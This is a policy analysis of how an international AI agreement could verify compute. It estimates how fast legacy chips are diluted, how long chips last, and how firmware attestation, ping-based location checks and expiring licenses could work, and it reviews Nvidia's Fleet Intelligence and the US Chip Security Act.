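Growth could also slow further. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recently started shipping its Rubin chips but had not recognized any revenue from them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about near-term AI development, projected growth of 2.25 times a year from March 2025 to December 2027. At that rate, the legacy share would be 9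 percent after three years instead of 6. After 2030, growth at these rates may not be possible if chips start to consume a significant part of the world's electricity.

Not all the chips that have been sold are running, either. Epoch AI estimated that the capacity operating at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The chips awaiting installation are the newest, so legacy chips make up a larger share of working capacity than of sold capacity. With capacity growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, a six-month delay makes that share about 1.6 times as large.

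How quickly old chips lose importance also depends on how capacity is measured. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak rate of 8-bit operations with the H100's, which its researchers consider the most useful single measure, though an imperfect one. In November 2026, Epoch AI also published an index of how well hardware runs AI agents, which takes into account memory and communication between chips. World capacity grew 4.6 times in a year on that index, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit operations. After one year, the older chips would supply 22 percent of capacity as measured by the index and 38 percent as measured by 8-bit operations. Old chips therefore lose importance faster if an agreement is about running agents than if it limits the number of operations in a training run.

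### From Hopper to Blackwell

Nvidia's latest completed change of generation, from Hopper to Blackwell, shows how fast new chips dilute the stock of old ones. Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between GPUs in confidential mode, which Hopper chips can't, so Blackwell can stand in here for a future chip with full verification features. The table sums the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's January 2026 data, measured in H100-equivalents. It includes Nvidia's versions for China and excludes chips sold before 2022.

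| Date | Ampere's share of Nvidia capacity | Hopper's share | Blackwell's share | Blackwell's share of Nvidia's sales that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 9% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| December 2024 | 7% | 82% | 11% | 41% |
| March 2025 | 5% | 66% | 29% | 77% |
| June 2025 | 4% | 54% | 42% | 87% |
| September 2025 | 3% | 43% | 54% | 95% |

Blackwell supplied more than half of Nvidia's capacity within a year of its first sales, which was fast even for Nvidia. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that new flagship chips took up to three years to reach a majority. Blackwell also went from nothing to 95 percent of Nvidia's sales in four quarters. By January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the B300, the second Blackwell model, made up most of the capacity Nvidia was selling.

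Google's TPUs turned over at a similar pace. Trillium and Ironwood, the generations to which Google extended its security architecture, made up about 71 percent of all TPU capacity sold between late 2022 and September 2025. Trillium had been on sale for only five quarters by then.

Blackwell's share of the world's capacity was much lower, because other companies also sell AI chips. The total stock grew from about 5.0 million H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 16.5 million a year later. The September 2024 stock made up 30 percent of the later total, and Blackwell accounted for 49 percent of the capacity added since, so its share of the total was 0.49 × 0.70, or about a third. Blackwell made up 58 percent of worldwide sales in the third quarter of 2025. If only Nvidia adopted verification features, more than 40 percent of new chips would therefore still lack them after Nvidia completed its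 changeover.

Capacity figures also understate how many old chips remain, because each Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. By September 2025, Blackwell supplied 54 percent of Nvidia's capacity but made up a quarter of the 9.2 million Nvidia chips in the data. For every Blackwell GPU, there were about three older ones that an inspector might have to count, update or move. Similarly, TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 rose by about 65 percent in number but doubled in capacity, because Google was moving to more powerful chips.

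These shares depend on the method used to estimate them. Epoch AI's older analysis put Ampere at 21 percent of Nvidia's capacity at the end of 2024, while its newer sales data give 7 percent. The sales data leave out A100s sold before 2022, but adding Epoch AI's estimate for those only raises the share to about 11 percent. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how Epoch AI estimated the mix of chips. It first inferred the mix from known clusters, which covered about a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue, and later relied more on Nvidia's sales disclosures. The newer data are the better guide, but such a large gap for chips at most five years old is a reason to leave a margin around any turnover estimate.

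If the stock of 16.5 million H100-equivalents grew 2.6 times in the year to September 2026, it reached roughly 43 million. The 5.0 million H100-equivalents sold before Blackwell would then supply about 12 percent of world capacity two years after Blackwell arrived, even if all of those chips still worked.

### The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years

Blackwell was ready to sell at the start of the period measured, but a chip with verification features that nobody has designed yet would take longer to arrive. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the most explicit published estimate of that wait. The report, from the same series as the proposal by Petrie and colleagues for sealed supervising processors, considers building such a processor into the accelerator itself. This option gives the best security but can't help chips that already exist.

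Petrie and Aarne estimate how long replacement takes by adding two periods. The first is the time to change all the leading accelerator designs, which they roughly estimate at one to four years, noting reports that Nvidia needs three years to take a major architectural change from design to rollout. CNAS similarly estimates 18 months to four years for hardening existing features. The second is the time for older chips to stop being useful for frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced models, which Petrie and Aarne put at 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. Together, the two periods come to between 3.7 and 7.9 years.

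The date when old chips stop mattering for frontier AI depends on when manufacturers begin active work on chips with verification features. If Nvidia and its competitors started at the end of 2026, that date would fall between about September 2030 and late 2034. Adding a processor to existing chips could be quicker, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such device in under two years.

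Petrie and Aarne cite Epoch AI for the 2.7 to 3.9 years, but the analysis they cite is the one on Nvidia's installed capacity, which doesn't contain that range. It reports that older generations supply less than half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after their introduction. The numbers do match the results of another Epoch AI analysis, which is probably where they come from. It measures what the researchers call the frontier lifespan of a chip:

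1. Researchers listed the AI models that were among the ten largest by training computation when their developers published them.
2. They identified the chip design behind each model, which gave them 149 models and 14 designs.
3. They dropped any design that had trained such a model in the previous seven months, because developers might use it again.
4. For each remaining design, they measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last top-ten model trained on it.

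The median lifespan for all designs was 2.7 years. For the five designs at least as new as Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, it was 3.9 years, with individual lifespans between 2.3 and 4.5 years. If this is the source, 2.7 and 3.9 are the medians of two overlapping samples, not the ends of an uncertainty range. The larger sample includes chips from before industrial-scale training. Epoch AI considers the newer sample more relevant, so 3.9 years is the better single figure, though it is based on only five designs.

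The estimates also start at different points. Epoch AI counts from the old chip's release, while Petrie and Aarne count from its successor's launch. H100 sales began about nine quarters before Blackwell sales. If that gap is typical, the last top-ten model trained on an old chip appears 6 to 20 months after the successor's launch, and the whole estimate falls to between 1.5 and 5.7 years.

Other choices push the estimate in the opposite direction. Step three leaves out designs still in use at the frontier, which may turn out to last longest. The H100 went on sale in the third quarter of 2022, so a lifespan of 3.9 years would have ended around the middle of 2026, but this is hard to confirm because developers often don't publish what hardware they used.

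A bigger problem for a treaty is that frontier lifespan measures how long a chip is used to train the ten largest models. The computation needed to rank among them rises every year, so developers stop using an old chip when they need more speed than it offers. But an agreement that caps training computation would set a fixed limit, and developers could still exceed it with chips too slow for the top ten. A cap would also stop the race that makes old chips obsolete. Epoch AI's figures for notable models, a larger group than the top ten, give some indication of how long chips remain useful. For designs from the V100 onward, the time from release to last use ranged from 0.3 to 6.5 years.

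For a verifier, the legacy share is therefore a better criterion. On the Blackwell data, with growth of 2.5 times a year from September 2026, chips sold before Blackwell would supply about 6 percent of world capacity 2.7 years after Blackwell's launch and about 2 percent after 3.9 years. So Petrie and Aarne's second period corresponds to a small legacy share, even though they probably derived it from something else. A simpler estimate adds one to four years for design to the 2.5 years that legacy chips need to fall to a tenth of capacity, for a total of 3.5 to 6.5 years. It assumes that nearly every manufacturer switches to the new features at about the same time.

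### The years before the first new chip

While engineers design the new features, companies keep buying chips without them. If the stock of these legacy chips grows 2.5-fold each year, it would increase from 20 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to 125 million in late 2027. The delay increases the capacity that the verifier has to deal with by other means, but it does not change how fast the legacy share falls once the new chips appear.

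Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies plan to build very large data centers between 2025 and 2030, and even AI development after 2030 may run on the machines they install now.

At this growth rate, starting sales of the new chips one year earlier would cut the final legacy stock by 60 percent. This is a reason to put simpler features into chips soon, even if engineers could build better ones later. The reason is weaker for features that a state could easily defeat, because a verifier would have to treat chips with those features as legacy chips anyway.

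### A small share of a large total

As new chips are added, legacy chips make up a smaller share of world capacity, even if none are removed. Suppose an agreement requires the protection that Nvidia advertises for Rubin, so that almost everything sold up to September 2026 counts as legacy. If world capacity then multiplies by 2.5 each year for three years, those chips will supply only 6 percent of it. But if they all work, they will still amount to 43 million H100-equivalents, as much computing power as 430 clusters of 100,000 H100s. Whether that is too much depends on how much computation a violation needs.

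Old chips become less of a threat as their share of total computing power falls, if a violation is dangerous mainly because it puts the cheater ahead of everyone else. Their share doesn't matter if the danger lies in a particular capability, such as designing a weapon.

World averages also hide differences between countries, because dilution depends on how fast each party's own stock grows. American export controls keep China from buying the newest Nvidia chips. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies held about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's sales data, Huawei's output is flat through 2025, at about 530,000 H100-equivalents a year. If China kept adding chips at that rate, all with verification features, and bought none abroad, the chips it held at the end of 2025 would still supply 41 percent of its capacity after three years.

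That case is pessimistic because Huawei will probably expand. Epoch AI also warns that its uncertainty ranges for Huawei are not rigorous. Still, the case shows how old chips could become a small share of the stock in the United States and allied countries while remaining a large share in China, where an American verifier would most want to check. Easing export controls for chips with verification features would speed up turnover in China, but it would also give China more computing power.

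### How long old chips last

Attrition could in principle remove the old chips that dilution leaves in use, as they break. There is much less evidence about attrition than about dilution. Companies announce new clusters but rarely announce that they have switched one off, and Epoch AI's researchers found it harder to track clusters that go offline than clusters that open.

People use "lifetime" to mean different things. A chip's accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the purchase price in its books. For an H100 that cost $25,000, an accounting life of five years means an expense of $5,000 a year. If the owner changes that to six years, the yearly expense falls to about $4,200 and reported profit rises, but the chip itself is unchanged. When the accounting life ends, the chip's value in the books is zero, or whatever its owner expects to sell it for, and it may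 still run. Its physical life is how long it works. Epoch AI uses "depreciation" both for the fall in a GPU's price and for the loss of GPUs through failure. A verifier would be misled if it treated a company's depreciation schedule as a forecast of when chips would go out of use.

To estimate how long chips physically last, Epoch AI drew on two studies of failures in large clusters. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia Titan GPUs for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. In 2024, Meta researchers reported 268 GPU-related failures among 16,384 H100s during 54 days of training Llama 3.1, a large language model. That is about one failure per GPU every nine years (16,384 × 54 / 268 ≈ 3,300 days).

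Both figures understate how long GPUs last, because many failures aren't permanent. A GPU error can interrupt a training run, but the GPU can work again after a restart or a repair. The Llama run stopped 466 times in those 54 days, mostly because of hardware, and Meta still finished it. The Titan study covers much older chip models. The Llama study covers less than two months, which is too short to measure whether chips fail more often in their fourth or fifth year.

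Epoch AI chose a middle value, an average life of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Of chips that start work at the same time, about 98 percent would then survive two years, 91 percent three, 75 percent four and half five. Adding these survival rates to the model makes little difference at first. With growth of 2.5 times a year, they lower the legacy share after three years from 6.4 percent to 5.8 percent. After five years they halve it, but only from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, because dilution by new chips has already made the share small. When Epoch AI tried average lives of three and nine years, the growth rate of the installed stock stayed at 2.3 times a year, and the estimate of the total moved only between 3 million and 4 million H100-equivalents.

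Epoch AI considers the lifespan of AI chips controversial, but thinks many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. The Nvidia and Google chips it counts for 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. That share is small, but it matters for verification because it is equivalent to 16 clusters of 100,000 H100s.

Owners also retire chips that still work, usually because newer ones do more with the same electricity and space. Many of the retired chips go to new owners. Epoch AI assumed that GPU prices fall by 30 percent a year, which roughly matches reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release. On that assumption, an H100 that cost $25,000 new would cost about $6,000 after four years.

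Epoch AI estimated that if the average GPU stays in its first data center for three years, second-hand chips supply less than a twelfth of total capacity, because the stock grows about twelvefold in that time. Although this share is small, resale keeps old generations in use longer. It also moves legacy chips from a few large companies, which inspectors could easily visit, to smaller buyers who are harder to find, at prices a cheater on a limited budget could afford. Attrition helps a verifier only when a chip has stopped working and someone can confirm it.

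### If the agreement limits chip production

Dilution depends on continued growth, but a treaty meant to slow AI development might cap or ban the manufacture of AI chips. Under a complete ban, the legacy share stays at 100 percent however many old chips break. Only attrition then reduces the remaining capacity, so the uncertainty about chip lifetimes becomes important. If the average life is five years, half of a group of new chips would still work after five years. If it is three years, about 9 percent would, and if it is nine years, more than 99 percent.

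A cap on production has a milder effect. Suppose the parties started with a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, froze production at its 2025 level of about 13 million a year, and required verification features in every new chip. The old chips would still supply 34 percent of capacity after three years and 24 percent after five, compared with 6 percent and 1 percent if production kept growing.

An agreement could allow manufacturers to make new chips only in exchange for old ones. Total capacity would stay constant, while the share of chips without verification features would fall as fast as factories could supply replacements. At the 2025 rate of production, replacing 20 million H100-equivalents would take about a year and a half once the new design was ready. If each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and costs $43,000, the price Epoch AI assumes, the chips alone would cost about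 $340 billion. The parties would also have to monitor the old chips until they were destroyed, because any that went missing would add to the world's computing power.

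## Adding verification by software and firmware update

Redesigned chips may take years to arrive, but a software or firmware update can reach chips already in use without anyone opening a server. What an outsider can learn from an update depends on where the new code runs. A chip's owner can easily install ordinary software on the server, but can also easily alter it. Firmware inside the chip is much harder to tamper with, but usually only the chip's maker can provide it.

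### Four places for the code

The shallowest place to add verification is the server's ordinary operating system. A small program there, called a monitoring agent, can read measurements from the chips and send them to a central service. Nvidia's agent collects data on GPU use, memory traffic, power draw, temperature and the state of the NVLink connections, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. Such data could help a verifier tell training from other work, because a large training run keeps thousands of GPUs busy for weeks with heavy traffic between them. But the owner controls the operating system and could alter the data before it is sent, or leave some servers out. If the developer signs the program, the owner can check that nobody has tampered with the download, but the verifier can't tell from the signature whether the owner is running the program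 unaltered.

A trusted execution environment solves part of this problem. The verifier approves a monitoring program, and the processor's attestation report then shows that this program produced the data. A company other than the GPU's maker can check the report. Intel, for example, runs a service that can check Nvidia's H100 and B200, according to Intel's *GPU Attestation*, although the certificates still lead back to Nvidia. But the evidence covers only the approved program, so the owner could run something else on the same chips an hour later, or on other chips the whole time.

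The third place is the chip's firmware. Only the maker can sign this code, so the owner can decline to install it but can't secretly modify it. If the firmware uses the chip's own secret key to sign a fresh random number from the verifier, the verifier knows that this particular chip was on at that moment and running known firmware. Hopper chips already hold such a key. An update achieves little on an older chip without one. New firmware could make the chip report a serial number, but any computer can send a copy of that number.

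The most extensive change is firmware that enforces operating licenses. The chipmaker must sign the firmware, and the issuer must sign each license. A working chip is then evidence that the issuer recently authorized it to run.

| Where the code runs | Who must sign | What a verifier can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the operating system | The developer, for the owner's protection | Usage data, if the owner is honest | The owner controls the system |
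| Program in a trusted execution environment | The verifier approves the code; the processor makers' keys sign the reports | Which program produced the data | Other programs stay out of view |
| Firmware that reports identity | The chip's maker | That a specific chip was on, with known firmware | The chip may never answer |
| Firmware that needs a license | The chip's maker and the license issuer | That a working chip recently had permission | Someone gains the power to stop the chip |

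### Timing a chip's replies

Once a chip can sign a message, a verifier can also estimate where it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares three ways to do so. GPS can place a device within about 3 meters, but its signals may not reach inside a data center, and an owner could fake them for about $200. Cell towers and Wi-Fi routers can place a device within 50 to 500 meters, but this method relies on insecure public infrastructure and typically needs an extra antenna on the chip. Timing a message to the chip and back can only place it within 10 to 1,000 kilometers, but IAPS favors this method because it is harder to fake and probably needs no new hardware.

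The method is often called ping-based location verification, after the short test messages that network engineers call pings. It has four steps:

1. The verifier sets up a server at a known place, known as a landmark.
2. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

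Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare an answer in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip and not from another computer closer to the landmark.

The travel time then limits the distance. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) / 2

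Suppose a company says that a GPU is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A landmark in Singapore pings it and gets a valid reply after 8 milliseconds. Signals travel through fiber-optic cable at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the GPU is at most 200 × 8 / 2 = 800 kilometers away. China's island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore and the mainland is farther, so the GPU can't be in either. Even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, the GPU could be no more than 1,200 kilometers away.

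If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the GPU could be up to 2,500 kilometers away. That range includes Hainan, so the test hasn't ruled out China. But it hasn't shown that the GPU is there, because a congested network could cause the same delay. Congestion only ever adds time, so the landmark can repeat the ping many times and keep the shortest result. A second landmark can also help. If one in Jakarta gets a reply in 9 milliseconds, the GPU is within 900 kilometers of Jakarta, which rules out China.

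Slow replies to pings are common. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post on checking chip locations, describes pings from British Columbia to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon's replies came back several times faster than Microsoft's, which took long enough for a signal in fiber to cross the Pacific.

An owner can therefore make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer than the speed of light allows. A smuggled GPU in Shenzhen can't pass the Johor test, however its owner sets up the network. An honest owner has good reason to give the chip a fast connection. CNAS (2025) recommended software of this kind, which lets the owner of a controlled chip prove that the chip is not in China.

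The time the chip takes to sign its reply counts as travel time, so each millisecond of signing adds 100 kilometers to the limit. A circle based on the speed of light holds even if the chip's owner has a private fiber line. IAPS warns that a smaller circle based on typical network speeds could be wrong, because such a line could beat those speeds.

Distance from the border also affects how often location checks succeed. IAPS used Japan and China for its case study, and Fukuoka, in southern Japan, is about 800 kilometers from the Chinese mainland. A chip would have to reply to a landmark in Fukuoka within 8 milliseconds to show that it is not on the mainland, which is realistic for a chip in the same region. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so the reply would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond, and checks in northern Vietnam would be inconclusive much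 more often.

Customs papers can't prove where chips are. In October 2026, American authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of GPU servers to China with documents that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Location checks on the servers' chips would have failed to confirm that they were in either country.

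Verifying an international agreement is harder than enforcing export controls. An export officer needs to know that a chip is not in China, while a treaty inspector needs to know that it is in the building where its owner declared it. Even at its best accuracy of about 10 kilometers, location checking can't distinguish that building from a hidden hall across town. IAPS thinks the export problem is probably worth solving on chips as soon as possible, but that the treaty problem still has several unresolved issues. Response times could still reveal movement. If a chip that has answered in 2 milliseconds for months suddenly takes 9, either the network has changed or someone has moved the chip, and an inspector can visit to find out which.

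### The cost of a network of landmarks

IAPS estimates that a software-only system of this kind would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for only 13 servers over three years.

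The two figures may differ because they assume different coverage. A dozen or so landmarks might cover the few countries through which most diverted chips pass, while locating chips anywhere in the world would take hundreds. Neither figure includes the chipmaker's work on the firmware or the time owners spend installing it. But even the highest figure is tiny compared with the price of the chips, since 100,000 H100s at $25,000 each cost $2.5 billion.

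The engineering looks manageable too. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the chips already have the necessary communication hardware, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update that lets them exchange messages with the landmarks. According to Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a small team of generalist software engineers built a working prototype on an H100 in a few weeks. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports, citing two people with knowledge of Google's operations, that the company already tracks its own AI chips and others in its data centers for security purposes. The prototype makes a long development period harder to justify, though it doesn't show that a system can withstand a determined opponent.

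Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared pings and physical inspections, which they consider the two best ways to check where chips are. They found pings more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. Their study concerns export controls, where the opponent is usually a smuggling company. IAPS thinks that pings combined with a central chip registry would make large-scale deception impractical for most opponents other than states. Under a treaty, the opponent is a state, so verification would require more inspections.

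### Licenses that expire

A location check can tell a verifier that something is wrong, but the chip keeps working. Firmware licensing would change that. For AI chips in service it is still a proposal, and would run roughly as follows:

1. The chipmaker signs and releases firmware that refuses heavy work without a valid license, and owners install it.
2. The verifier asks each chip for a signed report and confirms that the new firmware is running.
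3. The issuer writes a short file with the chip's identity and a limit, either a date or an amount of use, and signs it.
4. The owner loads the file. The firmware checks the signature, the identity and the limit.
5. If the limit passes before a new license arrives, the chip stops or slows down.

The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists offline licensing among the ways to enforce limits on who uses a chip or where. The owner can carry an offline license to the chip as a file, so the chip needs no internet connection. That would suit military and other closed sites, which can't answer pings from outside. IAPS describes a related feature, region locking, which disables a chip when nobody can verify its location. A milder version disables only some of the chip's abilities, such as fast communication with other chips, until the owner explains the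 problem. That would hurt large training runs most and barely affect small jobs.

The main benefit of licenses is that a cheater can't keep using a chip indefinitely after it stops reporting to the verifier. A verifier can't otherwise tell a hidden chip from a broken one, but a chip with a 90-day license stops working at most 90 days after someone moves it to a secret site.

A 90-day license can still leave enough time for a large violation. A hundred thousand H100s have a peak speed of roughly 10²⁰ operations per second. IAPS notes that an American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required owners to report clusters of that size. Running at a third of peak for 90 days, such a cluster would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A 30-day license would cut this to about 0.9 × 10²⁶, so the right license length depends on the limit in the agreement.

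Issuing the licenses would be easy. If 10 million chips each needed a new one every 30 days, the issuer would sign about four per second. Reliability would be harder. If the issuer went offline for longer than the licenses had left to run, lawful data centers would shut down, along with everything that depends on them. Longer licenses would reduce that danger but give a cheater more time.

The scheme also fails if an owner can go back to the old firmware. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, the company does not support a return to version 1.7.1 or earlier after an upgrade to 1.8.0 or later on some Hopper systems with confidential computing. But a treaty would need the chip itself to block the older version. The chip would also have to keep reliable track of time or use, and engineers would have to establish whether the silicon in each old generation can do that. If a chip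 can't sign a report at all, the verifier could not even confirm remotely that the owner had installed the new firmware.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to such a system in commercial use. When news of it emerged in December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that it was an optional update customers would install themselves, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* also described it as opt-in. By May 2026, Nvidia was presenting the service as generally available. An organization signs up with Nvidia and installs a software agent on its own machines. The service is free to owners and operators of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, according to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*,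 and the agent's code is open source, so owners can check what it sends.

In December 2025, Nvidia expected the service to start with Blackwell and was exploring ways to support Hopper and Ampere. The installation guide now includes Hopper, but the service's attestation works only on Blackwell and newer generations. A Blackwell owner can therefore offer signed proof that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. A Hopper owner can offer Nvidia only the agent's reports, which are the weakest evidence in the table above. However, Intel's service can check signed reports from the H100, a Hopper chip. Nvidia's guide describes attestation outside confidential mode, which may be why it excludes Hopper from attestation. If so, a verifier could still ask Hopper owners for attestation reports in confidential mode through another tool.

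On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for some customers. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that these are certain neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, outside the United States. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that the software will let Nvidia verify the identity and location of hardware when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, carries out inspections. Nvidia also plans its own physical checks after delivery. The company has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to customers that ignore it.

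Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar. Nvidia had sold about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, so the service covers at most about 1.4 percent of them. Those 100,000 GPUs would provide about 0.2 percent of the world's computing power in September 2026 if they were all Hoppers, or 0.6 percent if they were all Blackwells (about 250,000 of roughly 43 million H100-equivalents).

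Epoch AI's low estimate of the chips smuggled to China, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is more than that. The new requirement makes sense for cloud companies like Megaspeed, but it can't be used to enroll GPUs that have already left their buyer's building.

### Chips already sold and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make voluntary checks mandatory. According to The Standard, chipmakers would have to keep track of where their advanced AI processors are and alert the government to any suspicion that prohibited users have obtained them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026.

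*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central clause of a version of the bill. Within a year of the law's passage, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that are "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and it has to help verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, takes this to mean that the Commerce Department can choose among the listed types. On that reading, either pings or periodic audits at the buyer's site would satisfy the law.

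The most natural reading is that the duty begins when a chip is exported, reexported, or transferred within a foreign country. A GPU that Nvidia ships to Malaysia after the rule takes effect would need a mechanism. A GPU that arrived there in 2024 apparently would not, unless its owner sold it to another Malaysian company or sent it to Indonesia. A GPU that has been in Texas since 2023 would stay outside the law unless someone sent it abroad.

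When old chips are sold, the seller would often be a cloud company or a reseller, and neither can write firmware for Nvidia's GPUs. Either Nvidia would have to supply an update for each older generation, or the seller would have to rely on audits. The clause also requires verification only as far as practicable, using techniques feasible at the time, which could let the Commerce Department set looser requirements for chips that can't sign a reply.

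The Act is therefore of limited use to an international verifier. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and the Act does not cover the chips they keep in the United States. Another state checking American compliance with a treaty would learn nothing from it about those chips.

As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The Trump administration had discussed the group of export-control bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Congress was still considering them on December 3, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy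 group Alliance for Secure AI and supports the bills, guessed there was up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of them would pass. His guess wasn't specific to this bill.

If Congress passes the bill at the end of 2026, the Commerce Department could take until the end of 2027 to issue its requirement. Owners who had bought chips by then and never moved them would have no new duty. An earlier proposal from the bill's Democratic sponsor in the House, Bill Foster, would have given the department six months to write regulations, according to Reuters.

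### Objections from industry and the sponsors' replies

Nvidia's first objection, in 2025, was that there was no problem to solve. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taiwan, according to Transformer. He dropped that position in the Senate on December 3, 2026, acknowledging that computers with restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

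Technology and semiconductor trade associations also questioned whether the tracking was feasible and asked for more study. Supporters call these requests a delaying tactic, and they have a fairly strong case. They can point to the H100 prototype, Google's internal tracking and Fleet Intelligence itself. Nvidia also told Foster privately that his bill's requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarized in November 2026.

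Nvidia also argues that location checks are not foolproof, and supporters mostly accept this. AI Frontiers argues that an imperfect check would still give the Bureau of Industry and Security early warning of suspicious chips, so that it could investigate sooner and raise the risk for smugglers. That answer works for export controls, where catching more smugglers is a gain even if some escape, but less well for a treaty, where one missed cluster of 100,000 chips could be a major violation.

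Other critics fear that the mechanism would become a tool for surveillance, a kill switch or a new opening for hackers. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill contains a clause against kill switches and that location checks would use attestation functions already in modern GPUs, creating no new hardware vulnerabilities. The hardware claim seems right, but updates can introduce faults. Nvidia advises owners of some Hopper systems to avoid firmware version 1.6.0 in one security mode, because a known bug might make the GPU drop its connection to the server during startup. An owner with 50,000 GPUs would want to test new firmware for some time before installing it.

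The objection most relevant to international agreements is about trust. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warned that a badly designed law could damage foreign buyers' confidence in American chips. The 2025 draft postponed stronger measures, such as remotely slowing chips, until after a feasibility study, but CSIS found that it did not specify how to verify location if someone had broken the chip's trusted execution environment, or what would happen to users who faked their signals. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, asks whether the rest of the world will accept chips that Washington can track and perhaps shut down.

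The industry is divided on the bill. Perlo (2026) reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that a group of companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology supports the bill, which would presumably bring them business. Rehman criticizes the bill as too weak because it calls for "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand.

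### Owners who don't take part

Every method described so far needs the owner to install something, and an owner with a secret cluster won't. Nvidia can refuse to sell to a cloud company that doesn't run its software, but it has little leverage over the owners of chips it sold three years ago. It could offer security fixes only to owners enrolled in verification, which would put some pressure on ordinary companies and almost none on a smuggler.

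The verifier also can't tell why a chip is silent. Suppose 10 million chips are on the register and 1 percent are off on any given day for repairs, moves or lack of power. That makes 100,000 silent chips, as many as in a large training cluster. Inspectors could ask for an explanation when a chip has been silent for more than, say, 30 days, and visit a random sample of the sites involved, but this would bring back much of the physical work that software was supposed to avoid.

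Chips that answer every ping can still be used for forbidden work. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three questions: where a chip is, who uses it, and what they use it for. Pings answer only the first. According to The Standard, some Chinese companies rent computing power in overseas data centers full of Nvidia chips, and a location check would not detect this. Congress is considering a separate bill on that practice, the Remote Access Security Act. To check what the chips are used for, a verifier would need something like the workload certificates that Baker and colleagues propose, or devices attached to the cluster.

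An owner with physical access to a chip can weaken any protection that consists only of software and stored keys. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by its key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, which is promising, but the tests were small, far short of a hundred thousand chips.

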